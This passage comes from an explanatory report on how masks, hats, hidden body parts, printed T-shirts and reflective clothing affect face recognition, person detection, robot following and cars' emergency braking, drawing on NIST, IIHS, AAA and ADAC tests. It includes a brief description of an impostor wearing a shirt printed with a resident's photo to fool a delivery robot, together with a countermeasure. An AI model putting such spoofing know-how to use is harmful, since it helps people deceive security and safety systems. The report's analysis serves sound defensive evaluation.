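A robot can find a masked face and still fail to match it, because the mask covers some of the keypoints the program uses to align the face. Golob found that, with the HOG detector and five keypoints, a mask more than doubled the typical error in locating the keypoints, to 12.8 percent of the distance between the eyes, or about eight millimetres on an adult. This figure excludes faces the detector missed.

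The stored photograph normally shows a bare face, so a hat or mask also leaves part of it with nothing to match in the new image. Zeng and colleagues describe three ways to handle this. Developers can train a network to produce numbers that depend less on any one part of the face, leave the covered area out of the comparison, or have the software fill in the missing part before comparing. Filling it in risks misidentification, because the software has to invent the features that might distinguish two people.

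Retraining can recover much of the accuracy lost to masks. Golob trained a recognition program on bare faces, and it correctly identified 96.6 percent of bare faces but only 86.7 percent of masked ones. After further training on masked faces, it correctly identified 95.2 percent of them. But the program only had to choose among ten people, and the same software drew the masks for both training and testing. The improvement might be smaller with real masks that were not in the training images.

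### NIST's mask tests

The largest tests come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which evaluates face recognition programs that developers submit. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) used 6.2 million photographs from immigration applications and US border crossings. They digitally added masks to the border photographs, then had each program decide whether a masked border photograph and an unmasked application photograph showed the same person.

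Two error rates matter in this test:

false non-match rate = rejected pairs of the same person ÷ all pairs of the same person

false match rate = accepted pairs of different people ÷ all pairs of different people

For a delivery robot, a false non-match means refusing a parcel to the right resident, and a false match means giving it to the wrong one. To make programs comparable, NIST holds the false match rate constant, at one in 100,000 in the 2020 test.

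Programs written before the pandemic varied widely in how well they recognised masked faces. In slides from NIST (2020), one program's false non-match rate rose from 0.4 to 2.4 percent, while another's rose from 1 to 43 percent. In NIST's first round of results, many otherwise competent programs rejected between 20 and 50 percent of masked travellers, according to Biometric Update's *NIST testing shows accuracy of face biometric algorithms developed pre-pandemic lowered*.

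By November 2020, Ngan and colleagues had tested 65 programs submitted after mid-March. Their median false non-match rate on masked faces was about 25 percent lower than that of the older programs, and some developers had cut theirs by up to a factor of ten. The best programs rejected 0.3 to 0.5 percent of bare faces and 2.4 to 5 percent of masked ones. They were about as accurate on masked faces as the best programs had been on bare faces in mid-2017. Yet some newer programs that did well on bare faces rejected 10 to 40 percent of masked ones.

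For the median newer program, the false non-match rate rose with the height of the mask on the face. Compared with a bare face, a mask below the nose multiplied the rate by about 6, one in the usual position by about 20, and one that reached almost to the eyes by about 30. Wide masks caused about 1.5 times as many false non-matches as rounder ones. Many programs also made more errors with black or red masks than with light blue or white ones, but Ngan and colleagues could not identify why.

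Masks generally did not make programs more likely to accept a stranger, as long as the stored photograph showed a bare face. When both photographs showed masks, most programs produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches, probably because the masks made different people look alike. A robot that registered its residents while they wore masks could therefore confuse them with one another. Programs from two companies, Idemia and Pensees, avoided most of the increase in false matches. Ngan and colleagues suggest that software could first check for a mask and, if it finds one in either photograph, compare only the area around the eyes.

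The newest results for masked faces are much better. Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a software company's summary of NIST results from December 2023, gives the best false non-match rates as 0.13 percent for bare faces and 0.60 percent for masked ones, so a mask still made a rejection between four and five times as likely. Both rates were measured with a limit of one false match in a million, which is stricter than the limit used in 2020. Even so, the best rate for masked faces was no more than a quarter of the 2020 rate, although the two tests may have used different mixes of masks.

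Neurotechnology has a commercial interest in these results, since it reports that its own program came third, with 0.75 percent. Another company's result shows how much the choice of software matters. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that Iris ID's program rejected 1.08 percent of people in a later test that compared border photographs with one another, at the same false match rate of one in a million. The best programs of 2023 had a lower error rate on masked faces than Iris ID's program had in this test, though the two tests used different pairs of photographs.

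### From a border photograph to a robot

A robot has a harder task than the programs in NIST's tests. The travellers in those tests mostly looked at the camera, and each program compared only two photographs at a time. A robot may have to compare a face with those of 200 residents, while the robot is moving and the person is looking at the lift. The masks in the tests were also added digitally, so they could not affect the camera as real masks can. A dark mask, for example, may make the camera brighten the whole picture and overexpose the skin around the eyes.

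The 2020 Biometric Technology Rally tested the camera as well as the software. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 96 percent accurate with masks* reports that the camera failed to capture a usable image in 6 percent of attempts with bare faces and 14 percent with masked faces. The software then failed to find a face in a further 1 percent of the masked attempts. The 8-point increase in camera failures is larger than the false non-match rate of the best programs in NIST's 2020 test, so better matching software alone would not have solved the problem.

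Repeated attempts to recognise a masked person may not help much. A person can turn to face the camera or step out of a shadow, but Ngan and colleagues note that a mask can make a program fail systematically. In that case, fifty images from a robot's camera may all produce the same error. The robot could ask the person to pull the mask below the nose for a moment, or accept a delivery code instead. In 2016, when Facebook found a face but could not identify it, it could ask the uploader's friends to name the person.

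These tests give no false non-match rate for hats or sunglasses, because NIST varied only the masks, and Wilber and colleagues measured only detection. An ordinary hat that sits above the eyebrows probably has a small effect, because it covers none of the 5 or 68 keypoints that Golob used. A low brim that shades the eyes could have a larger effect. Sunglasses cover the area that a program relies on most when the wearer also has a mask on, so wearing both could hinder recognition much more than wearing either alone. These estimates don't apply to glasses or hats that carry a pattern computed to deceive the software.

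A robot can misread a person's expression even when it recognises the person. Golob found that a mask increased the typical error in locating 68 facial keypoints, including those around the lips, from 6.6 to 17.1 percent of the distance between the eyes. The larger error is about 11 millimetres on an adult, enough to hide a slight smile. If the software must choose from a fixed list such as "happy", "neutral" and "angry", it will still give an answer, based largely on the eyes and eyebrows. It could report a smiling resident as neutral, and a robot that adjusts its behaviour to people's moods would then respond to the wrong mood.

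### Faces printed on T-shirts

Clothing can also add a face where there should not be one. Ibsen and colleagues used 100 T-shirts, each printed with a different computer-generated face. At least two of the eight volunteers wore each shirt. The volunteers posed in eight ways, which produced 1,608 photographs. Another 19 people posed without such shirts, for comparison.

The researchers ran RetinaFace, MTCNN and the dlib detector on the photographs. The table gives the average across the three detectors for four of the eight poses.

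| Wearer's pose | Real face found | Printed face found |
|---|---|---|
| Facing the camera | 100% | 100% |
| Looking down | 96.2% | 100% |
| Wearing a mask | 97.4% | 99.8% |
| Hands over the face | 7.6% | 99.2% |

The detectors treated a picture of a face as a face, as they had learned to do. The program had two faces to choose from when the wearer's own face was visible, but usually only the printed one when the wearer covered their face with both hands. In earlier experiments by the same group, an impostor wore a shirt printed with the photograph that the recognition system had stored. Two such systems accepted the printed face about 99 percent of the time.

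Ibsen and colleagues were concerned with automated border gates, but the corridor robot could make the same mistake. Someone who printed a resident's portrait on a shirt and hid their own face might be able to collect her parcel. A mask would not hide their face well, since the detectors still found nearly all the masked faces.

In the proposed remedy, RetinaFace draws boxes around faces, and YOLOv7, the detector on the Woven City robot, draws boxes around people. The software then compares the top of the lowest face box with the top of the highest person box, because a real face is near the top of the body and a printed one is at chest height.

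Suppose the image is 720 pixels high and the person box starts 40 pixels from the top. A real face that starts at 70 pixels is 30 pixels below the top of the box, or 0.04 of the image height. A face printed on a shirt that starts at 380 pixels is 340 pixels below it, or 0.47. A limit of 0.35 separates the two. Because the software uses the lowest face, it detects the shirt even when the wearer's own face is visible.

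In the test, a limit of about 0.3 to 0.4 separated every T-shirt photograph from every genuine one. The best of five earlier methods, which examined only the face or its depth, had an error rate of about 12.5 percent. The perfect result may not hold for other photographs, because the researchers chose the limit using these same ones, all of which showed one person against a plain wall. A robot in a lobby cannot enforce that condition as a border gate can. If a tall man stands beside a child, the lowest face and the highest person box belong to different people, and the software could mistake the child's real face for a print. To avoid this, a robot would first have to match each face to its own body. The check would also fail if someone held the shirt up in front of their head.

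### Following someone whose face is hidden

A robot that follows a person usually sees their back, so it has to recognise them by something other than their face. The most useful clues are the colour of the clothes, the person's build and the way they walk. Clothes cover most of the body, and a camera can record their colours in a single image. To measure a person's walk, the robot has to watch them take several steps, and a long coat can hide their legs. A depth camera can estimate height whatever the person is wearing, but many people are of similar height.

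*Robotic Contextual Awareness for Human-Robot Collaboration and Environmental Understanding* (Rollo, 2026) describes a robot that follows one chosen person and ignores everyone else. The software converts each detected figure into a list of numbers, much as a face recognition program does with a face. It stores the average and spread of the target's numbers, and accepts a new figure as the target if its distance from that average is below a threshold.

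A simplified version shows why clothing matters. Suppose a robot stores only three numbers for the woman in the corridor. Her red coat has an average colour value of 0.80 with a spread of 0.05, her height is 1.70 metres with a spread of 0.04, and she takes 1.9 steps per second with a spread of 0.1. For each number, the software subtracts the average and divides by the spread. It then combines the three results:

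distance = √(z₁² + z₂² + z₃²)

It accepts anyone whose distance is below 4.

| Person | Colour | Height | Steps per second | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman in her red coat | 0.83 | 1.72 | 1.95 | 0.9 | Follow |
| The woman without her coat | 0.30 | 1.70 | 1.90 | 10.0 | Ignore |
| A stranger in a similar coat | 0.78 | 1.78 | 2.05 | 2.5 | Follow |

After she takes off the coat, her height and walk still match perfectly, but the change in colour outweighs them. The robot also accepts the stranger, whose height and walk match less well. A real network uses many more numbers, and an engineer can't simply label one of them "coat". But if most of them depend on clothes, the network makes the same errors.

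The robot can adjust to gradual changes. After Rollo's software recognises the target, it uses the new image to update both the stored description and the threshold. In a simple version of this method, each update keeps 90 percent of the old average and adds 10 percent of the new value:

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × new value

This helps when the woman walks from daylight into a dim hallway and her coat appears darker from one image to the next, but not when she steps into a room, hangs up the coat and comes out. The first image of her without the coat is already above the threshold, so the software rejects her and does not learn her new appearance.

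If the robot updated its description regardless of the threshold, nine images would bring the stored colour in the example close enough to accept her without the coat. At ten images per second, that takes less than a second. But if the robot were following a stranger by mistake, it would learn the stranger's clothes just as quickly. Rollo's software limits this risk by slowing the updates when the distance suddenly jumps, so a brief disturbance has less effect on the stored description.

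Keeping the person in view is safer than having to find them again. *Adap-RPF* (Situ, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for following someone through a crowd and demonstrates it on a real mobile robot. The software evaluates 50 possible positions behind the person. It predicts where everyone nearby will walk, then estimates how much each pedestrian would block the robot's view from each position. It favours positions that are about 1.5 metres from the person and have a clear view of them.

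Situ and colleagues designed this method for crowds, but it could also help when someone changes clothes. As long as the woman stays in view, the robot can track her by position alone, even while she takes off her coat.

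## Does hiding the head or part of the body stop a robot from detecting a person?

Detectors miss slightly more people when their heads are partly hidden, and many more when their legs are hidden. The best evidence comes from Khoshkdahan and colleagues, who used European street photographs to compare people with different parts of the body hidden. No published camera test appears to have compared the same people with and without a hat, so the effect of a hat alone can only be estimated.

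### Heads, arms and legs

Each pedestrian in the photographs has 17 labelled keypoints: the nose and both eyes, ears, shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles. A keypoint counts as hidden if an object, another person or the pedestrian's own body blocks the view of it. For each one, Khoshkdahan and colleagues calculated a gap:

gap = miss rate when the keypoint is hidden − miss rate when it is visible

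With the threshold at 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5 percent of all pedestrians on average. The average gap was 21.1 percentage points for the lower body, 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head.

These gaps give approximate miss rates. If a share h of the keypoints is hidden, then

miss rate when visible = overall miss rate − h × gap

Across all 17 keypoints, 39.3 percent were hidden, so the miss rate when a lower-body keypoint is visible is about 22.5 − 0.393 × 21.1 = 14.2 percent.

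| Keypoints | Gap in percentage points | Missed when visible | Missed when hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hips, knees and ankles | 21.1 | about 14% | about 35% |
| Shoulders, elbows and wrists | 12.2 | about 18% | about 30% |
| Eyes, ears and nose | 4.7 | about 21% | about 25% |

The true shares differ by keypoint. The eyes and wrists were hidden on nearly half of the pedestrians, and the shoulders least often. For the head, using one half instead of 39.3 percent hardly changes the estimate, giving 20 and 25 percent.

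### How much the detectors differed

The detectors differ widely, which the averages don't show. The next table gives each detector's overall miss rate at a threshold of 0.25 and its gap, in percentage points, for three of the keypoints.

| Detector | Overall miss rate | Left ankle hidden | Left shoulder hidden | Nose hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.6% | 6.4 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| F2DNet | 11.4% | 11.7 | 9.3 | 4.2 |
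| YOLOv12-X | 18.9% | 32.9 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| YOLOv12-S | 19.8% | 32.7 | 14.7 | 5.6 |
| YOLOv12-S, trained further on pedestrians | 22.9% | 20.9 | 12.7 | 3.7 |
| CSP | 25.1% | 16.8 | 13.6 | 2.8 |
| ALFNet | 34.1% | 28.7 | 15.7 | 4.4 |
| MGAN | 41.9% | 31.8 | 15.5 | 4.7 |

A hidden ankle mattered more than a hidden nose for every detector, but the ankle gap was about five times as large for YOLOv12-X as for Cascade R-CNN. The two YOLOv12 detectors without further training are general-purpose programs and the closest in the table to the YOLOv7 detector on the Woven City delivery robot. Further training on street photographs of pedestrians cut the smaller one's ankle gap from 32.7 to 20.9 points, although its overall miss rate at this threshold rose slightly.

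When a person's leg is hidden, a detector often still finds the person but with a lower confidence score. When the researchers accepted every box from Cascade R-CNN, regardless of score, a hidden right knee raised the miss rate by only 1.6 percentage points. The increase was 6.8 points when the minimum score was 0.25 and 12.6 points when it was 0.75. A robot with a low threshold could therefore detect many people behind a low wall whom one with a higher threshold would miss, but it would also raise more false alarms.

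The scoring method may partly explain the gap between hiding the legs and hiding the head. Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues note in *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022) that the people who labelled these photographs estimated the full extent of each partly hidden body. If a parked car hides a man from just above the waist down, and the detector draws a box around the visible 45 percent of his height, that box's overlap with the labelled full-length box is 0.45. The test requires 0.5, so it counts a miss. If only his head is hidden, which is about an eighth of his height, a box around the rest overlaps by about 0.87 and counts as a detection.

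### Seen from behind

The detectors could find people without seeing their faces. All eight missed a smaller share of people facing away from the camera than of people facing it, by an average of 3.3 percentage points at the 0.25 threshold. People seen from the side were the hardest to detect. Combining the gaps with the share of pedestrians in each group gives average miss rates of about 19 percent from behind, 23 percent from the front and 26 percent from the side. Khoshkdahan and colleagues note that side views are especially important for safety, because someone seen from the side is often crossing the road.

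This result also makes the small gap for the head harder to interpret. A face that is turned away counts as hidden, so many of the hidden eyes belong to people who were walking away, whom the detectors found relatively easily. If an eye is hidden in half of all pedestrians and its gap is 4 points, the detectors missed about 24.5 percent of people with a hidden eye. People seen from behind make up 30 percent of all pedestrians, or about three-fifths of those with a hidden eye, and the detectors missed 19 percent of them. The detectors must then have missed about a third of the others with a hidden eye, who include people seen from the side and people whose heads were behind an object. An object in front of the head may therefore matter more than the 4.7-point average suggests, though it probably often hid other parts of the body too.

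Posture made as much difference as a hidden head keypoint. The detectors missed people standing with straight legs close together more often than people with bent or spread legs, by an average of 6.8 points. The difference was between 11 and 12 points for the two general-purpose YOLOv12 detectors. People with straight arms were also harder to detect than people with a bent elbow, by 4.9 points. A resident waiting for the lift may therefore be harder to detect than one walking towards it, even if neither wears a hat.

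### Why these figures are not the effect of a hat

Khoshkdahan and colleagues compared different people in existing photographs, rather than covering a person's ankles or head and repeating the measurement. A pedestrian whose ankles are out of sight is often behind a parked car that also hides the knees and hips, so the difference they found for hidden ankles includes the effect of everything else the car hides. They also checked whether distance could explain their results, because distant people look small. When they repeated the analysis with only figures taller than 110 pixels, every difference stayed in the same direction and most changed little.

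The study did not give anyone a hat to wear, and its labels could not have recorded most hats because none of the 17 keypoints is on the crown of the head. A person in a baseball cap may have all five head keypoints visible and would then count as having nothing hidden, while a bareheaded person seen from behind would have a hidden nose and eyes. A hat also adds a new shape to the person's outline, which hiding a keypoint does not.

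### How much of the body can be hidden

Gilroy and colleagues studied how detection changes as more of the body is hidden. They assembled 724 images containing 820 people, with between 0 and 99 percent of each person's body hidden. Real objects hid the person in some images, and in others the researchers pasted an object over a fully visible person. To measure how much of the body was hidden, they adapted the "rule of nines", which doctors use to estimate the area of a burn. The original rule counts the head and each arm as 9 percent of the body's surface, and each leg as 18 percent.

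The seven detectors tested were all trained on the COCO image collection. In general, the share of people they found began to fall sharply once more than half of the body was hidden. RetinaNet, the weakest overall, began to fail at about 30 percent. By the original rule, the hat and scarf on the woman in the corridor hide at most 9 percent of her body, well below either level. Hiding both legs would hide 36 percent, enough to affect RetinaNet but not most of the others. The larger effect of hidden legs in the European street scenes is plausible because many of those pedestrians were small in the image and had more than their legs hidden.

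Two fast single-pass detectors, SSD and SSDlite, still found most people with up to 60 percent of the body hidden, but they raised about 100 times as many false alarms as Faster R-CNN, a slower detector that first proposes regions to examine. In one image of a partly hidden person, Faster R-CNN produced four boxes, and the correct one had a confidence score of 0.88. SSD produced 84 boxes, and the correct one scored about 0.2, so a threshold of 0.25 would have discarded it.

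Gilroy and colleagues also separated the 568 people whose heads were visible from the 252 whose heads were hidden, and ran three of the detectors on each group. Detection declined in both groups as more of the body was hidden, and the researchers concluded that these detectors were not biased towards visible heads. This agrees with the small head gap in the European study. But they were still comparing different people, and a head covered only by a hat would count as visible.

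A robot can hide more of a person than any hat does, simply by coming close. Suppose its camera is one metre above the floor, points straight ahead and has a vertical field of view of 45 degrees. At a distance of one metre, the image covers heights from about 59 to 141 centimetres:

1 metre ± 1 metre × tan 22.5° = 0.59 to 1.41 metres

When a person 175 centimetres tall stands close to the robot, its camera captures only 47 percent of their height, cutting off the head, the feet and most of the lower legs. At three metres, the same camera captures the whole person. At close range, distance sensors therefore matter more than a clear view of the head.

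### Detectors that rely on the head and shoulders

Some older detectors depended more on the upper body. *Exploring Human Vision Driven Features for Pedestrian Detection* (Zhang, Bauckhage and colleagues, 2015) describes one that compares the colours and edges in each small patch of an image with those in the eight patches around it. AdaBoost, the training method that Viola and Jones used for faces, then selected the most useful comparisons. The researchers mapped the 100 comparisons with the highest weights and found that the head and shoulders were the most informative area.

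Zhang and colleagues' detector missed 35.0 percent of pedestrians on the Caltech benchmark, compared with 56.3 percent for the colour-and-edge detector they started from. It also did well when people were partly hidden. They attributed this to its reliance on the head and shoulders, which objects in the street are less likely to hide. The shoulders were the least often hidden keypoints in the European data, which supports the last part of that explanation.

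The 2015 result is compatible with the small gap the newer study found for covered heads. Zhang and colleagues examined which measurements carried the most weight in their detector, and did not test how many people it missed when only the head was covered. A large hat could still plausibly lower the score more in a detector like theirs than in one that draws evidence evenly from the whole body.

The risk is greater if a detector looks only for the head and shoulders. In *Robust Head-shoulder Detection using Deformable Part-based Models*, Dayangac, Wiede and colleagues (2015) trained such a detector because conventional ones had trouble with partly hidden people. It outperformed earlier methods in a test for assisted living, where furniture can hide a resident's legs. But a hat takes up a larger share of a smaller target. In the earlier HOG example, the hat changed about 5 percent of the cells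 in the full window, but it would change 15 percent of the cells in the top five rows, which contain the head and shoulders.

### Hats seen from above

The clearest warnings about hats concern ceiling-mounted depth cameras, which shops and offices can use to count people without recording their faces. The software converts each distance the camera measures into a height above the floor, then looks for the shape of a head above a pair of shoulders. One method divides the top 40 centimetres of each raised shape into 20 horizontal slices and counts the pixels in each.

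A bare head produces low counts near the top and much higher ones at the shoulders. A wide-brimmed hat changes this pattern. Seen from above, a head 15 centimetres wide and 19 long covers about 220 square centimetres, while a round brim 40 centimetres across covers about 1,260, so the software measures a surface more than five times as large at a height where it expects only a head. The brim also hides much of the shoulders from the camera.

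Milesight, a sensor maker, says in its guide *Factors Affecting Accuracy* that its sensor will not recognise someone in a fisherman's hat, because the hat makes the person look unlike a human in the depth data. It says the same of someone carrying a cardboard box on one shoulder. The guide includes no test figures, but a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product.

Luna, Macias-Guarasa and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Headgear Accessories Classification Using an Overhead Depth Sensor* that earlier detectors based on the shape of the head and shoulders performed poorly when people wore hats, caps or backpacks. They used recordings of 25 people and 21 items of headgear to train software to tell covered heads from bare ones by their shape, and it was right about 95 percent of the time. This result does not show how many people wearing headgear a person detector would miss.

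Another 2017 study, *Robust People Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Time-of-Flight Camera* by Fernandez-Rincon, Fuentes-Jimenez and colleagues, comes closer to an answer. The researchers first sorted shapes into "person" and "not a person", with relatively poor results. They did better after adding a separate class for people in hats and caps. Their test contained 8,592 views of people, 1,579 of them with headgear, and the improved detector missed 335 views in total. The researchers did not report how many of the missed views included headgear, but even if all of them did, the detector would still have found 79 percent of the views with headgear.

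A neural network may be better at detecting people with unusual heads. *DPDnet* (2020), another detector for overhead depth cameras, was tested on people with various heights and hairstyles, and it outperformed the other methods on three sets of images without retraining for each one. These results apply to cameras that point straight down and measure only shape. A wheeled robot usually sees people from the front, back or side, so a hat leaves the torso and legs in view.

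### The missing hat test

*FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) provides data that could give a better answer for ordinary cameras. It contains 32,000 images of about 50,000 people, published to help developers check whether vision programs work equally well for everyone. The labels mark about 14,000 people in hats or caps and 2,000 in headscarves, but the main person-detection results concern skin tone, hair type and perceived gender.

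Hair changes the outline of the head, as a hat does, so results for hair offer indirect evidence about hats. Gustafson and colleagues compared six hair types, including dreadlocks and baldness, among people with the lightest and the darkest skin tones. Faster R-CNN found between 96.7 and 99.2 percent of the people in each group. A modest hat may make as little difference. But the researchers counted all predicted boxes without a strict confidence threshold, so hair could have lowered some confidence scores without causing a miss. Hair type had a larger effect on how accurately the boxes fitted than on whether the model found people.

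Comparing the hat wearers in such a collection with everyone else would not isolate the effect of the hat. People often wear hats in bright sun, on building sites or while playing sport, and the light, background and posture all affect detection. A simulator could avoid this problem by changing only the hat. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes tests on simulated pedestrians in different weather and raises the question of how clothing affects detection, but it has no data on the same person in different clothes.

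Software that checks whether workers are wearing hard hats provides weaker evidence that robots can detect people whose heads are covered. The system in *Automatic Safety Helmet Wearing Detection* (2018) first finds moving objects, then decides which ones are people, and only then looks for helmets. It could not work if a helmet usually prevented person detection. But its developers claimed success only "to a certain extent", and they did not separate the effect of helmets from other reasons the system missed workers, such as distance.

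A proper test would compare photographs of the same people in the same positions bareheaded, in a cap, in a wide-brimmed hat and in a hood. It would also report the confidence scores, because a hat can lower a person's score without causing a miss. If a hat lowers someone's score from 0.94 to 0.80, a robot with a threshold of 0.6 still detects them. But if a parked car also hides their legs and lowers either score by 0.3, the robot detects them without the hat, at 0.64, and misses them with it, at 0.50.

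## Can ordinary clothing, costumes or disguises defeat person detection?

Ordinary clothing can prevent some cars from braking for a pedestrian. The best-documented case involves reflective strips, which people wear to be seen at night. Umbrellas and backpacks, which change a person's outline, have also caused collisions in tests. A squad of US Marines reportedly evaded a military detector with a cardboard box and a fir tree.

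Most of the evidence comes from test tracks, where a dummy crosses the road and researchers record whether the car stops. These tests measure braking rather than detection. A car may fail to brake because its detector missed the dummy, or because other software didn't apply the brakes after the dummy was detected.

### Reflective strips at night

Automatic emergency braking cuts the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27 percent overall, but earlier studies found no such benefit on unlit roads at night. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, therefore examined whether brighter clothing or street lighting would help.

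For the institute, Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three small SUVs from 2023: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. All three cars use at least one forward-facing camera, and two also have radar. Each car approached a crossing at 40 kilometres per hour while an adult dummy crossed from the near or far side of the road. The dummy wore one of four outfits:

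- black clothes
- black clothes with a reflective running jacket
- black clothes with reflective strips, three centimetres wide, on the limbs and major joints
- white clothes

The jacket and strips were retroreflective, so they sent light back towards its source. This makes them look very bright to a driver, who sits close to the headlights. Strips on the joints also help drivers by showing the movements of walking, which people recognise easily.

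The researchers tested every outfit with no street lighting, at 10 lux and at 20 lux, the level US federal guidance recommends for crossings. Two directions, four outfits and three lighting levels made 24 combinations, all with low-beam headlights. Two more combinations used high beams, black clothes and no street lighting. Each car made up to three runs per combination, but the researchers stopped after two if both gave a clear result. The 167 runs average about two per combination for each car.

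The cars hit the dummy in 59 percent of the runs. The numbers of collisions in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Car | Runs | Collisions | Share of runs | Average speed reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 55 | 46 | 84% | 22% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 59 | 52 | 88% | 41% |
| Subaru Forester | 53 | 1 | 2% | 98% |

The next table, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), shows each car's average speed reduction with low beams. A reduction of 100 percent means the car stopped before hitting the dummy. A car that slows by 39 percent hits the dummy at about 24 kilometres per hour, but with only 37 percent of its original kinetic energy.

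| Car | Street lighting | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
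| Subaru | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Subaru | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Neither the Honda nor the Mazda ever slowed for the dummy with strips on its limbs. The Mazda's results are clearer evidence that the strips were responsible, because it slowed for every other outfit at every lighting level. At 20 lux, adding the strips to black clothes cut its average speed reduction from 84 percent to zero. The Honda's runs without street lighting can't be used to judge the strips' effect, because on low beam it didn't slow for any outfit. Under street lighting, however, it braked for black and white clothes but not for either reflective outfit.

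The Subaru, a production car from 2023, hit the dummy only once, when the dummy wore the strips under 10 lux of lighting. It otherwise stopped for every outfit.

With the dummy in black and no street lighting, high beams increased the average speed reduction of the two weaker cars, from 0 to 40 percent for the Honda and from 30 to 68 percent for the Mazda.

### Why the strips might matter

The cause is unknown. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have treated the strips on black clothing as separate pieces rather than a whole person. At night, the black sleeves and trousers between the strips almost disappear into the background, while the strips stand out.

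The older HOG method shows how this could lower a score, because its rescaling of each block makes weak edges count for less beside a very strong one. Suppose a black sleeve against a dark road produces an edge of strength 20, and a strip adds an edge of strength 200 in another direction. If the block contains no other edges, the value for the sleeve's outline changes as follows:

without the strip: 20 ÷ 20 = 1.00

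with the strip: 20 ÷ √(20² + 200²) ≈ 0.10

The arm's outline then contributes a tenth as much to the score as before. This is only an illustration, because the carmakers have not published their detection methods and newer detectors probably work differently.

The Mazda's results fit the conjecture that broken outlines hinder detection. In the dark, it slowed more for a reflective jacket, which brightens the whole upper body without dividing it into pieces, than for black clothes. The Honda did not slow even for the jacket, so broken outlines may not explain its failures. Its software may fail on very bright clothing of any shape, or a bright torso above dark legs may be enough to break the outline.

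### How far the result goes

The study tested three car models with one adult dummy and about two runs per combination. Kidd and Spivey reported averages without statistical tests, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. For instance, the Honda slowed more for white clothes at 10 lux than at 20. Chance is a less likely explanation for the zeros with the strips, because each weaker car produced them in both crossing directions and at all three lighting levels.

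The dummy's outfit also differed from real workwear, which usually has reflective strips on bright orange or yellow cloth. Kidd and Spivey note that the brighter cloth might preserve the human form, and leave the question to later research.

IIHS's earlier night-time ratings showed little sign of the problem. The Subaru received the highest grade, "superior", and the Honda was rated "advanced", while the Mazda was not evaluated. The standard dummies in those tests wore black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard dummies may encourage carmakers to design their software too narrowly, and recommend that testing organisations vary the clothing.

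Both carmakers responded to Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows that Two Auto-Braking Systems Can’t See People* (2025). Mazda said its engineers were already using the results, especially for night-time conditions. Honda said it would analyse the "non-standard" tests closely to improve future models. Neither offered an explanation. Kidd told Streetsblog that pedestrians should keep wearing reflective strips at night, because drivers can see them and respond.

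### Real workwear

Later tests used the clothing that Kidd and Spivey had left for future research. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the American motoring organisation AAA, tested cars with an adult dummy wearing a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material. The outfit met Class 3 of the US standard for high-visibility clothing, which road workers and emergency crews commonly wear. Four cars approached the dummy at 40 kilometres per hour, by day and at night without street lighting, and each car made five runs in each condition. The table shows how many times out of five each car avoided the dummy.

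| Car | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, workwear | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, workwear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

At night, the four cars together avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs when it wore ordinary clothes and 13 of 20 when it wore workwear. But the Honda gave no warning and did not brake in any of its five night runs with workwear, though it responded in three of five with ordinary clothes.

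Five runs are too few to show whether the clothes affected a particular car. If they made no difference, there would still be about an 8 percent chance that all three of the Honda's responses came in the ordinary-clothes runs. The IIHS test makes the result more convincing, because another Honda also failed to respond to a pedestrian target in reflective clothing at night. The Chevrolet's improvement from one success to three could easily be due to chance.

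In daylight, the workwear did not worsen any car's performance. The Tesla braked automatically every time the dummy wore workwear, but in none of the five runs with ordinary clothes. In those five runs it gave a warning, and the test driver then released the accelerator. The car slowed through regenerative braking, in which the electric motor recovers energy from the wheels, and this was enough to avoid the dummy in three of the runs.

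The night runs also show how little time a detector has. At 40 kilometres per hour a car covers 11.1 metres per second. With very hard braking, at 9.8 metres per second squared, the shortest stopping distance is

speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 11.1² ÷ (2 × 9.8) ≈ 6.3 metres

In one run with ordinary clothes, the Honda began to brake 9.9 metres from the dummy and stopped 1.4 metres short. In another run, it began to brake at 5.9 metres and hit the dummy at 17.5 kilometres per hour. At the approach speed, the car covers that four-metre difference in about a third of a second. Clothing that delays detection by only a few camera images can therefore cause a collision.

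AAA also compared these cars with 2019 versions of the same models. None of the older cars responded to the dummy in any night run, so the 12 successes out of 20 are a clear improvement.

### Vests, low reflectors and school bags

The newest test is less reassuring. In 2026, the German motoring club ADAC tested a Mercedes-Benz CLA, a Tesla Model Y, a BYD Seal, a Hyundai Tucson, a Dacia Duster and an Opel Astra at night. Heute's *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht*, an Austrian news report, describes the results:

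- All six cars stopped for an adult dummy in an ordinary warning vest.
- Almost all detected an adult in standard reflective workwear too late to stop, or not at all.
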